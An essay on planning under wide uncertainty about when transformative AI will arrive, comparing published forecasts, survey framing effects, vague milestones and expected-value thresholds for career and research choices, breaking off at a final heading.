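# Acting on very uncertain beliefs about when transformative AI will arrive

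## Forecasts of when AI will arrive, and how wide they are

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence capable enough to change civilisation, such as AI that doubles the rate of technological progress or that could take power from humanity if its aims went wrong. Published forecasts of its arrival run from next year to well past 2100, and a single person's forecast often covers most of that range. AI safety research tries to keep such systems under human control and working towards what people want, and its value today depends partly on when the systems arrive.

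Suppose someone thinks that AI could arrive next year or in 150 years. She might move into safety research, donate to it, start a five-year doctorate, or carry on as before. Whether such an uncertain belief can favour any of these options depends on what kind of belief it is. The easiest case to start with is one where she can assign probabilities to different arrival dates.

### The probability terms, with one example

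Suppose she arrives at the numbers below, where years are counted from now and each year within a row is equally likely.

| Arrival in | Probability | Running total | Probability of each year | Hazard rate in the row's first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years 1–4 | 10% | 10% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Years 5–10 | 18% | 28% | 3% | 3.3% |
| Years 11–30 | 22% | 50% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Years 31–70 | 25% | 75% | 0.63% | 1.25% |
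| Years 71–150 | 15% | 90% | 0.19% | 0.75% |
| Later, or never | 10% | 100% | – | – |

This is a probability distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible date so that the probabilities add up to 100%. The running total, called the cumulative probability, is the chance that AI has arrived by a given date. Hers is 28% after ten years and 39% after twenty.

The median is the date at which the running total reaches 50%, here thirty years away. The mode is the most likely single year, and hers is a tie between years 5 to 10, at 3% each. (The row for years 31 to 70 holds more probability only because it covers forty years.) The 80% interval leaves out the earliest and latest tenths of the probability, so hers runs from the end of year 4 to the end of year 150, which her offhand remark described reasonably well.

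The hazard rate is the probability that transformative AI arrives in the coming year, given that it has not arrived yet. She originally put 50% of her probability on the first 30 years and 0.625% on year 31. If it has not arrived by the start of year 31, her hazard rate for that year is 0.625% divided by the remaining 50%, or 1.25%.

Expected value is an average in which each outcome counts in proportion to its probability. A precaution worth 100 if AI arrives within ten years, and nothing otherwise, has an expected value of 28. The expected arrival date is harder to calculate because it depends on what "later" means in the last row, which she has probably never thought about. If each of the first five rows counts at its midpoint, together they contribute about 35 years to the average. The last row adds 25 years if "later" means around year 250, and 100 years if it means around year 1,000,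 so her average arrival date is about 60 or 135 years away. The median is 30 years in both cases, which is a good reason to report medians.

### Current forecasts

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who works on risks from AI, has a distribution of roughly this shape. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), he argues that everyone should have one like it, and that people should plan for the whole distribution rather than a single year. His reasons are that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range, and that most of them individually have wide distributions.

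The most detailed public forecasts come from the AI Futures Project, a small research group whose executive director, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a leading advocate of early dates. The group forecasts several milestones separately. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "automated coder" as existing once an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. "Top-expert-dominating AI", or TED-AI, is at least as good as the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is the group's closest milestone to what Ord is forecasting. A reader asked in the comments whether the update's charts meant a 50% chance that, by July 2029, AI could design and program a robot to win a university competition, leaving the physical work to others, and was told that they did.

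The "superhuman AI researcher" milestone comes between these two. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) places it roughly where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the best human researchers without any AI. That post, dated 10 November, is the group's latest, following *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) from August and a log of older medians in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The blogger Scott Alexander, who has worked with the group, gives his own numbers in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*.

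| Forecaster | Milestone | Median | 80% interval, or other stated spread | Date of statement | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | Transformative AI | 2038 | 3 to 100 years ahead | 2026 | Forethought |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | TED-AI | End of 2030 | 2027 to after 2050 | Early 2026 | Forethought; AI Futures Project |
| Eli Lifland | TED-AI | About mid-2033 | – | April 2026 | AI Futures Project |
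| Brendan Halstead | Automated coder | Before 2030 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035 | August 2026 | Lifland and colleagues |
| Scott Alexander | AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 2034 | 25% by 2027, 75% by 2045 | Before November 2026 | Astral Codex Ten |
| Ege Erdil, co-founder of the research institute Epoch AI | Full automation of remote work | 2045 | – | Cited in 2026 | Forethought |
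| Metaculus, a public forecasting site | Artificial general intelligence | About 5 years ahead | Very broad | Cited in 2026 | Forethought |
| Six AI Futures authors | TED-AI | – | 35–65% before 2028 | November 2026 | Lifland and colleagues |

(Lifland's figure takes his January median of early 2035 and subtracts the year and a half by which the group moved its TED-AI medians in April.)

Some of these forecasts draw on others in the table. Alexander writes that he mostly defers to AI Futures, and that he favors Lifland's later dates over Kokotajlo's earlier ones. Kokotajlo chose a slower growth rate for one input of his August forecast partly because Lifland and another researcher thought the true rate was slower. AI Futures Project also records that in 2021 Lifland was discounting early dates on the rule of thumb that people who go into AI safety tend to be the ones who expect AI soon. The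 table is made up largely of such people, so its dates should skew early, and it would be a mistake to count their agreement as several separate pieces of evidence.

Surveys of broader groups produce wider forecasts. In 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues asked thousands of researchers who had presented at the main AI conferences when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The combined forecasts, which Ord reproduces, have 80% intervals that run from years to centuries, though answers in such surveys also change with the wording of the question. Ord also reproduces Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading estimates, in which every 80% interval is at least fifty years wide.

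Even forecasters known for expecting AI soon, such as Kokotajlo, put substantial probability on later dates. In a Forethought essay, Ord uses Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution to calculate the chance that TED-AI arrives in each US presidential term: 28% in the current one, 35% in the next, 13% in the one after that, and 24% later still. The corresponding hazard rates for the three terms are 28%, 49% (35 out of the remaining 72) and 35% (13 out of 37). So if TED-AI had not arrived by the end of the second term, the odds under Kokotajlo's distribution would be about two to one against its arriving in the third.

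Alexander puts a quarter of his probability on dates after 2045. He calls this a residual uncertainty that he might be wrong about everything, and adds that some smart people do think AI will be slow. He has no particular mechanism in mind for a late arrival. Much of the probability that people give to distant dates is probably also an allowance for their own model being wrong. That allowance is sensible, but it gives them little reason to choose one distant century over another.

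Some forecasts are narrow. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that systems amounting to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" were possible by 2026 or 2027 and almost certain by 2030. Someone who believes this can plan much more easily than Ord can.

### Reading a mode as a median

The gap between mode and median has caused confusion. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives in 2027, and many readers took the title for a prediction. In November 2025 the authors added a note explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and their medians were somewhat later. At publication, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031.

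When AI Futures Project released a new model at the end of 2025, several newspapers compared its outputs with the group's old modal year and reported that the predicted date had slipped. The group replied that the newspapers had compared a mode with a median. Part of the apparent delay came from this change of statistic. The real delay was smaller, with Kokotajlo's median moving from 2028 to the end of 2030.

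All of these distributions rise quickly to an early peak and then fall slowly over decades, which makes them easy to misread. Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution peaked in 2028, but he put only 27% on arrival by then. Anyone who remembers only the peak year will think the forecast has failed if that year passes without transformative AI arriving, even though the forecaster had said it probably would.

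### How far the medians have moved since 2020

Kokotajlo and Lifland have the longest public record of changing their minds. The medians below are for artificial general intelligence, which both now equate with TED-AI. The oldest ones are rough conversions from answers to other questions, and Kokotajlo's November 2020 figure refers to a "point of no return" rather than a capability.

| Date of statement | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
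|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | – |
| November 2020 | 2030 | – |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 by December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Most of the movement has been towards earlier dates, but both men moved their forecasts later during 2025. They moved them earlier again in April 2026 because AI was writing software better than they had expected, and the length of the tasks it could complete was doubling faster than they had assumed.

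Other forecasts have moved the same way. Over five years, the average forecast on Metaculus fell from about fifty years away to about five. The AI researchers Grace and colleagues surveyed shortened their estimates by about 30% in the year between the two surveys. Ord quotes the policy researcher Helen Toner, who observed that before ChatGPT "short timelines" meant ten to twenty years, roughly what people with "long" timelines now expect.

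Lifland's record suggests that the old forecasts had some value despite such large shifts. In 2021 he gave transformative AI roughly a 10% chance of arriving by 2036, 50% by 2060 and two-thirds by 2100. A median of 2033 falls in the early part of that range, which he had called unlikely but had not ruled out. A wide distribution is supposed to give several outcomes some probability, which then shifts between them as evidence comes in. Someone who remembered only "2060" from his 2021 forecast would have missed the chance he gave to much earlier dates.

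The largest recent jump came in November 2026. METR, a research nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, sent four researchers to Anthropic for eleven weeks. It reported on 5 November that the company was making progress very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI. METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland and colleagues converted this finding into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model-based forecasts, Kokotajlo's, had put the chance of an acceleration that large by November at less than 4%.

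All six authors now expect a superhuman AI researcher during 2027, though their methods give dates more than a year apart. A straight line through recent gains in "research taste", the skill of picking good ideas to pursue, gives July or September 2027. An exponential curve through workers' own reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. The group's full model has a median of February 2027 when restricted to runs that match METR's estimate of the current acceleration. These dates are close together compared with the intervals in the table of forecasts, but much of the evidence behind them comes from one company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

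There are other reasons to be careful with the November numbers. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence in METR's report on the ground that it was proprietary, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), so outsiders can't check the central estimate. The forecasts also assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. Since August the group has forecast how soon AI could arrive if development went as fast as is technically feasible, and AI will arrive later than that if governments or companies hold it back. The November figures are therefore not strictly comparable with the older ones.

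The 4% forecast is only weak evidence of a mistake, because a forecaster who gives many events a 4% chance will see some of them happen. But surprises of this size are also to be expected when distributions are too narrow, and part of the post examines what was wrong with the model. If the distribution was too narrow in August, narrowing it further in November because of one partly redacted report would be an odd way to correct it.

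Some people who found the report alarming changed their forecasts less. In *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He thinks a plan is bad if it needs more time than that, or if it fails when 2027 passes without incident. Mother Jones reports that the consensus among people who worry about AI takeover is still that the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months. The AI Futures forecast of 35–65% for TED-AI before 2028 also leaves 35–65% for 2028 or later, which is likely enough to need a plan.

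### Four conditions behind "next year or in 150 years"

The woman with the table of numbers is in a fairly comfortable position because she has one distribution over one reasonably clear event. Others could use the same words to mean something quite different. A *wide distribution* is a single probability distribution whose 80% interval covers several decades or more, as hers and Ord's do. A distribution has a *heavy tail* if the probability of late arrival falls so slowly with time that the average arrival date may be infinite. A *vague event* is a milestone without sharp boundaries, so two people could agree on every fact about a given year and still disagree about whether AI had arrived in it. An *imprecise belief* takes a whole set of probability distributions to represent, because the evidence does not single out one.

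## Vagueness about which event is being dated

Suppose the woman with the table of probabilities has a complete and accurate history of the next two hundred years. If her question was clear, she can look up the answer. But if AI doubled the rate of technological progress in 2034 and only became able to take power from humanity in 2051, she might still not know which year to write down. No further fact would help her, because she has to decide which of the two events she was asking about.

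Before she had the book, uncertainty about timing and vagueness about the event would have felt the same to her. She would have said that AI might arrive in ten years or in thirty, and blamed the difficulty of predicting the future. The book removes her uncertainty about timing, so any spread that remains in her estimate comes from being unclear about which event she is dating.

### The hikers and the cloud

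Ord disagrees with the many commentators who consider "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) a useless term because nobody can say exactly where it begins. In his Forethought essay, he compares AGI to a layer of cloud around a mountain. Hikers planning to climb through the cloud to the peak bring ropes to tie themselves together where they can't see far, and cameras for the view from above. Visibility falls so gradually that at no step can they say they have just entered the cloud. But they are plainly inside it at some point and plainly above it later, so they were right to bring the ropes and cameras.

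The hikers made their plans from far away, where it hardly mattered exactly where the cloud began. As Ord admits, the concept is much less useful to them once they are in the haze. The same goes for forecasts. Suppose people would argue for five years over whether transformative AI had arrived. Ord's 80% interval covers almost a century, so the dispute would barely affect his plans. Amodei's forecast spans only a few years, so the dispute would last longer than the whole period it covers.

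Ord thinks it is already debatable whether AGI has arrived. He mentions a February 2026 piece in *Nature* which argued that current systems count as AGI, though he would set the bar higher. In October 2026 Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news report. The survey defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its original training. On that definition, 22.3% said that AGI already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years, and 3.9% thought it impossible.

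The survey was small, and some of the disagreement is about technology rather than words, since 52.4% of the researchers thought AGI still needs a fundamental breakthrough. Even so, more than a fifth of the researchers would say the event has already happened, while most of their colleagues think it is still to come.

### Whether Ord's milestones belong together

Ord gives three examples of the threshold he has in mind for transformative AI: AI that could take over if its aims went wrong, AI that has made 50% of people permanently unemployable, or AI that has doubled the global rate of technological progress. He chose this threshold because people will mostly want their plans to produce results before it, and plans that take longer will probably be seriously disrupted.

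Commenters objected that each of these is vague on its own. One did not know how anyone would establish that AI "could take over", and expected people to argue about it for years, as they have about AGI. Another asked which people the 50% refers to. About a quarter of the world's labour force worked in primary agriculture in 2019, mostly on small farms that AI might affect only indirectly. An office worker who loses her job may still find one in a shop in her parents' village.

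A more damaging objection is that the three events could happen years apart. One reader found it plausible that AI would first double the rate of progress, then make half of people unemployable, and only years later become able to take over. He could also imagine takeover coming first. He would therefore forecast a separate distribution for each event, and link the three because fast progress on one makes the others more likely to come soon.

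Someone else replied that the gap before takeover would be short. If half of all people were unemployable and technology was advancing twice as fast, he argued, AI would probably be doing AI research too, with the conceptual work going more than 100 times faster than today. He thought that ten years of human work on algorithms, followed by a month of retraining, would take AI from top human level to wildly superhuman. With the algorithmic work going 100 times faster, the total would be a little over two months. The counterargument was that researchers would soon use up the ideas that work on existing chips and then have to wait for new ones. AI might also do most paid work for years while remaining well below human level at other things. The reader who had raised the objection became less sure of his ordering but did not withdraw it.

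I don't think anyone can settle how far apart the milestones will be by reasoning alone. Until someone does settle it, a single date for "transformative AI" includes an unstated guess about their spacing.

The time between these events matters even for Ord's own forecast, because he describes what he is dating in two ways. He joins his three examples with "or", which would put the date at the earliest of them. But when he presents his distribution, he describes AI that could take over *and* is doubling the rate of progress, which would put the date at the later of those two.

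Ord conceded in reply that his milestones are vague and could be reached at different times, but said that he knew of no crisp definition that would serve the same purpose. He wants to know the deadline for solving alignment (the problem of giving AI the aims its makers intend) or pausing AI development. If he forecast a checkable milestone instead, such as AI able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, he would still have to forecast how its date relates to that deadline. Such a milestone also draws attention to the wrong thing, because its date would depend on the last 1% of jobs. People may keep some of those for humans because of legal responsibility or personal relationships, which don't affect whether alignment is solved in time.

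This is a good reason to prefer vague milestones to crisp ones, but it doesn't justify combining three of them. Another reader suggested copying historians, who date the end of the Middle Ages by events in politics, technology and culture, and averaging the years, which gives about 1480. Such an average is harmless in a textbook, but it could badly mislead someone with a deadline, because the events she cares about might all happen in other years.

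### Two questions to AI researchers, decades apart

Describing an event differently can change a forecast a lot, even when the descriptions seem to mean the same thing. The best evidence comes from surveys that the research project AI Impacts has run since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, whose wide forecasts Ord reproduces. The 2022 round covered researchers who had recently published at either of two leading AI conferences, and the 2023 round drew on six venues.

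Some respondents were asked when unaided machines could do every task, a milestone the surveys call "high-level machine intelligence". Others were asked when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which the surveys call "full automation of labor". Both groups were told to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people will adopt.

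An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. But the researchers' combined forecasts put the automation of every occupation much later than the automation of every task.

| Survey | Respondents | 50% chance of every task | 50% chance of every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
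| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The last row comes from AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, describes the survey. AI Impacts invited researchers at 19,874 addresses, got replies from about 10%, and removed people it had invited by mistake. It warns that the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to at the venues it draws on. The answers were more than 18 months old when they were published, so even the newest row shows what researchers thought before the advances of 2025 and 2026. The 2022 and 2023 figures are older still.

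Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap, and Portfolio reports that it is still unexplained in the latest survey. One possible cause is the order of the questions. Before dating full automation, respondents had to forecast when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. People who have just thought of such an occupation will probably give a later date for all jobs. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, but that difference seems unlikely to explain a gap of seven decades.

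Respondents may also have had different events in mind. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for AI that can do every task moved one year earlier, while the date for AI that can do every occupation moved 28 years later. Forecasts of a single event should not move in opposite directions, although the two surveys reached different people.

Some of the gap may come from how the question was asked rather than how the milestones were defined. In 2023 Grace and colleagues gave half of their respondents a probability and asked for the year, and gave the other half a year and asked for the probability. For the milestone about tasks, the first group's answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years and the second group's within 34. Both groups saw the same definition, so a clearer one would not have removed this difference.

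Later writers can make the event even vaguer. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the 69-year gap as a framing effect, but describes the earlier milestone as AI that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". That is a much lower bar than doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Under that description, the gap would not be very puzzling, because AI could match typical workers in most professions long before it outperformed the best workers in every profession.

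AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* treats the two questions as versions of the same question and pools the 2023 answers, which gives a median of 2073. Reporting that date is more honest than quoting only 2047, as most people do. But if the questions describe different events, 2073 isn't the median forecast for either of them.

### How much of the width comes from wording

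Some invented numbers illustrate the effect of pooling. Suppose the woman with the table cannot decide which of Ord's three milestones she means by "transformative AI". Her median estimates are about 8 years until progress doubles, 15 until AI is able to take over, and 40 until half of people are unemployable. She gives the three meanings weights of 30%, 40% and 30%. For each milestone, her 80% interval runs from half the median to twice the median, and the logarithm of the arrival time follows a bell curve.

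| | Progress doubled | Able to take over | Half unemployable | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 30% | 40% | 30% | – |
| Median | 8 years | 15 years | 40 years | 16 years |
| 80% interval | 4–16 years | 7.5–30 years | 20–80 years | 6–52 years |
| Chance within 10 years | 66% | 23% | 0.5% | 29% |
| Chance within 20 years | 95% | 70% | 10% | 60% |

Each probability in the last column is the weighted average of the three beside it. The late end of the interval is four times the early end for each reading alone, and about nine times for the mixture.

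Variance, a standard measure of spread, shows how much of this comes from wording. The variance of a mixture is the average variance within the readings plus the variance between their averages. On the logarithm of the arrival time, where going from 8 to 16 years counts the same as going from 20 to 40, the sum is:

total variance (0.69) = within readings (0.29) + between readings (0.40)

So about 58% of her spread exists only because she has not said which event she means.

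Suppose she then learns enough about AI progress to halve the spread within each reading without changing the medians. Halving a spread divides its variance by four, so the first part falls to 0.07. The second part is still 0.40, so wording now accounts for 84% of the remaining variance. Even if she knew that the events would come in exactly 8, 15 and 40 years, her 80% interval would still run from 8 to 40.

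Evidence could also help her by showing that the milestones fall close together. If takeover becomes possible a couple of months after the other two, every reading gives nearly the same date and she no longer needs to choose. But she cannot learn from AI progress which milestone she meant.

The mixture, which weights the possible readings, is a sensible way to interpret somebody else's forecast when she can't tell which milestone he had in mind. If she can't defend any particular weights, she needs a set of distributions instead. For her own plans, she can pick the event herself.

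### Picking the event

The event worth dating is the one after which the planned action stops working. This keeps the correct point in Ord's reply, that planning depends on the deadline, and allows different plans to have different deadlines.

If the five-year doctorate she was considering were in alignment, her research would stop being useful once AI could take over or once automated researchers could do the same work better, whichever came first. Neither survey question is a good guide to that date, because AI could seize power or replace an alignment researcher before it outperforms every surgeon and truck driver. If she were training as an accountant instead, she would want to know when firms will stop hiring accountants. That could be long before machines can do every job or, if the law requires a human signature, some time after they can do an accountant's job.

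The choice of event can reverse a decision. With the invented numbers, a twenty-year project that fails once AI can take over has a 70% chance of running out of time. The chance is 10% for a twenty-year project that fails only when half of people are unemployable. The mixture gives 60%, which is wrong for both projects.

Her deadline will usually be vague too, because her research may lose its usefulness gradually rather than on a single day. She can allow for that by aiming to finish before the decline begins.

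## When a wide distribution can still rank options

The woman with the table of probabilities has now picked the event that would end her plans. Suppose her probabilities for it are the ones she started with. They are spread widely, but they can still help her choose between options. By contrast, *What to Do If You Take AGI Seriously*, an early-2026 guide for general readers, complains that serious forecasters "hedge so carefully they leave you with nothing to act on".

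Someone considering a doctorate can act on an uncertain belief about when transformative AI will arrive if it lets her rank her options, given what each would be worth to her at each arrival date. Forecasters can supply only the probabilities. They don't know what a doctorate would be worth to her if AI arrived in 2034, and if she doesn't know either, a narrower forecast may not help her much.

### Adding up over the dates

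To compare her options, she works out the expected value of each one across all the arrival dates:

value of an option = sum over all dates t of P(arrival at t) × value of the option if arrival is at t

"Never" counts as one of the dates. If an option could change the date, as campaigning for a pause might, she uses the probabilities that would hold if she chose it. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) also recommends considering both how likely each scenario is and how much good a strategy would do in it.

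The width of the distribution does not appear in the formula. Suppose that preparing for AI costs 4, and returns 20 if AI arrives within 20 years and nothing otherwise. One forecaster is sure that AI will arrive in years 18 to 27, and thinks each of those ten years equally likely. A second spreads 30% of the probability evenly over the first 20 years, 40% over years 21 to 200, and the remaining 30% over later dates and "never". The first forecaster's 80% interval covers eight years, while the second's begins in year 7 and ends some time after year 200, if it ends at all. Yet both give a 30% chance that AI will arrive within 20 years, so for both the expected return on preparing is 6, which is more than it costs.

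Both give a 30% chance to arrival within 20 years, so preparing is worth 0.3 × 20 − 4 = +2 to each of them, while doing nothing is worth 0. They should both prepare, even though they disagree about almost everything else.

The width of a distribution can still change which option is best. Suppose the preparation takes ten years to finish and pays off only if AI arrives in years 11 to 20. The person with the narrow belief still assigns that period a 30% probability, so preparing is still worth +2 to her. The person with the wide belief assigns it only 15%, which makes preparing worth −1 to him. He should therefore do nothing, and he can rank the two options as clearly as she can.

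In the original example, preparing is the better option when the probability of arrival within 20 years is above a threshold of 4 divided by 20, or 20%. The woman with the table gives arrival within 20 years a 39% chance, so preparing is worth +3.8 to her. She doesn't have to work out whether 39% is too low, because she would make the same choice at 25% or at 95%.

Thresholds also make some disagreements between forecasters irrelevant. Ord and Kokotajlo have medians about eight years apart, but both put more than half of their probability on the next 20 years, so both should prepare. Erdil should too if his 2045 median for the automation of remote work is a reasonable proxy for transformative AI, since that would put his probability just over half.

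### What a perfect forecast would be worth

Someone with a near-term probability of 30% would still do better if she knew the true date before deciding, because she would prepare only if AI was going to arrive in time. She would gain 16 in 30% of cases and nothing in the rest, for an average of 4.8. Without knowing the date she averages 2, so perfect foresight would add 2.8. This equals the 4 she loses if she prepares and AI doesn't arrive in time, multiplied by the 70% chance of that happening.

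| Chance of arrival within 20 years | Best choice now | Value of that choice | Value with perfect foresight | What foresight adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Do nothing | 0 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 20% | Either | 0 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 30% | Prepare | 2 | 4.8 | 2.8 |
| 60% | Prepare | 8 | 9.6 | 1.6 |
| 90% | Prepare | 14 | 14.4 | 0.4 |

Foresight helps her most at the threshold, where she is least sure what to do. It helps little at 5% or 90%, because it would rarely change her choice.

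Real forecasts are imperfect, and many are worth nothing to her because they wouldn't change her decision. Suppose she starts at 30% and expects a new study to move her to either 25% or 35%. She would prepare in both cases, so she shouldn't pay for the study. If it were equally likely to move her to 10% or 50%, it would be worth 1, because half the time it would stop her from preparing when preparing has an expected loss of 2.

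### Where guidance runs out

At exactly 20%, her belief gives her no reason to prefer either option, but she expects to lose nothing by tossing a coin. Her belief also makes no difference to her choice if one option is best at every date. For example, a company whose AI system is leaking customers' data should fix the leak whether transformative AI arrives in 2028 or in 2128.

Other failures are more serious. The sum may have no finite answer, which can happen if late arrival is likely enough and an option's value keeps growing with the date. Or the evidence may not single out one distribution. If she could defend a near-term probability of 10% as easily as one of 30%, she would have good grounds both for preparing and for doing nothing. This problem can also arise with a fairly narrow belief, and many people with wide beliefs don't have it.

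### Ord's argument for using the whole distribution

Ord's argument in his Forethought essay amounts to using this sum. He starts from the lasting disagreement among experts. Someone with a narrow range of dates has to think that the equally well-informed people who disagree with her are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly than she is, but Ord points out that among equals this happens half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no single person is in a good position to judge all their evidence and rules of thumb. Ord thinks it would be reasonable to simply mix the 2023 distributions of Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra.

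This is convincing for most people, but some are better informed than others. METR's researchers at Anthropic saw unpublished evidence, so they may be entitled to a narrower range. Ord's advice to have a broad distribution also leaves a lot open. Two people could both follow it, with one putting 15% on transformative AI arriving in the next 20 years and the other 60%, and they would then make opposite choices about preparing.

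Ord also warns against planning for a single date. Someone who planned only for the next US presidential term, the most likely one in Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast, would ignore the 65% of his probability that falls outside it. They would have no protection if AI came sooner, and would miss whatever they could have done with the extra time if it came later.

*Timelines to what?*, a 2026 blog post about career planning, describes someone who could start a policy job in January 2027 or first spend two years on a master's degree. The degree would make her work 40% more valuable each year until the end of 2036 and make no difference after that. Her median date for transformative AI is the end of 2033. If she treats the median as a deadline, she can do seven years of ordinary work or five years of work worth 1.4 times as much, so the options tie. When the post replaces the median with a distribution,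 the degree is slightly better.

The same choice looks different under the two distributions described above. The table below counts a year of work, up to 2036, only if AI has not arrived by the end of that year. It treats 2027 as the woman's year 1 and spreads Kokotajlo's probabilities evenly within each presidential term, so the current term's 28% is split equally between 2027 and 2028.

| Belief about arrival | Straight to work | Master's first |
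|---|---|---|
| End of 2033, for certain | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| The woman's distribution | 8.5 | 9.2 |
| Kokotajlo's early-2026 distribution | 4.7 | 4.4 |
| Kokotajlo's median (end of 2030), for certain | 4.0 | 2.8 |

Both distributions are wide, but each is enough to rank the two options, and the rankings differ. Someone who shares Kokotajlo's distribution should go straight to work, though the degree is only about 7% worse. If she planned around his median alone, the degree would look 30% worse, and she could easily turn it down despite having other good reasons to take it.

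The post then argues that this choice depends on when the important decisions about AI will be made, rather than on when transformative AI will arrive, because people will make such decisions both before and after its arrival. It uses rough figures that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt endorsed in conversation: 15% of the importance falls before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. The degree makes no difference to the last 40%. Over the other 60%, going straight to work scores 60, and the degree, which misses the 15% before 2029, scores 1.4 × 45 = 63.

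The ranking reverses when the post counts work before 2029 as three times as effective as work in the following eight years. The degree then scores about 60 and going straight to work about 87. But the factor of three is very uncertain, since it comes from answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey. A factor of 1.2 would make the options tie. Her choice depends much less on small changes to the arrival dates than on whether early work is more effective.

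### Choosing a convenient date, or waiting for a certain one

Ord worries that government ministers will take this uncertainty as permission to believe whichever credible date suits them. He compares them to a mayor who learns that the volcano beside his town has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor carries on as before, because the experts also find it credible that the volcano won't erupt.

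The mayor has treated an 80% chance as if it were 100%. An evacuation plan that would be useful only next year is still worth making if it costs less than a fifth of what it would save in an eruption. Ord also describes a version in which some experts expect an eruption within a year and others in ten years or more. The town then needs both an evacuation plan, in case the eruption comes soon, and earthworks to divert the lava, in case there is time to build them.

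Ord thinks waiting for the uncertainty to go away is no better, because it is very unlikely to be resolved until the events are upon us, when only the bluntest responses will be left. Suppose the woman waits ten years, AI doesn't arrive, and she learns nothing else. She would then put the chance of AI arriving over the following 20 years at 22 out of the remaining 72, or 31%, compared with the 39% she started with. She would still be about as uncertain as before, and would have run a 28% risk of AI arriving while she waited.

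She would probably learn something else in ten years. METR's report on Anthropic changed several forecasts substantially within days. If she expects evidence like that next month and her decision can wait until then, she should wait. Ord's point is an argument against waiting for certainty, which is what people tend to mean when they say it is too early to act.

### The book that keeps 80% of its value

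Ord applies this to writing a book. He reckons a book needs about five years to have a real impact, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. He used to think this was too long, but he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at only about one in five, so a book keeps about 80% of the expected value it would otherwise have had.

Whether 80% is enough depends on what else he could do. If the alternative paid off immediately, the book would have to be worth 1.25 times as much to match it. That is a low bar, since people's best option is often several times better than their second best. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains the best about half the time after allowing for AI. (He also expects safety work to be less neglected later, which favours acting now and may matter more than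 the risk of finishing too late.)

The 80% figure is specific to Ord's beliefs. *Timelines to what?* interprets Greenblatt's forecasts as giving roughly a 50% chance that AI research will be fully automated by March 2031. If full automation made a book begun in 2026 useless, the book would lose half its expected value and would have to be worth twice as much as the alternative to match it. Ord has since said that a five-year project might lose as much as 50% of its value, but that this loss is easily outweighed if the project would otherwise do ten times as much good.

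Ord also simplifies by treating the book as worthless if AI arrives within its first five years and as fully successful if AI arrives later. A book has probably not done all it could if its readers have had only one year to act on it. The woman gives AI a 13% chance of arriving within five years, so Ord's method would put the book's expected value at 87% of its full value. If the value instead built up evenly over the ten years after those five, the figure would be only about 73%. She might well still write the book, but she should use the lower figure.

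Ord's own experience is less persuasive than his arithmetic. He hesitated to write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on threats to humanity's future, because he thought AI might be too close. He is now very glad he wrote it, since many people working on those threats tell him it inspired them. But he can look back on the decision this way only because transformative AI did not arrive in the meantime, so the fact that his gamble paid off doesn't show that it was a good one.

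### Whether research on arrival dates changes decisions

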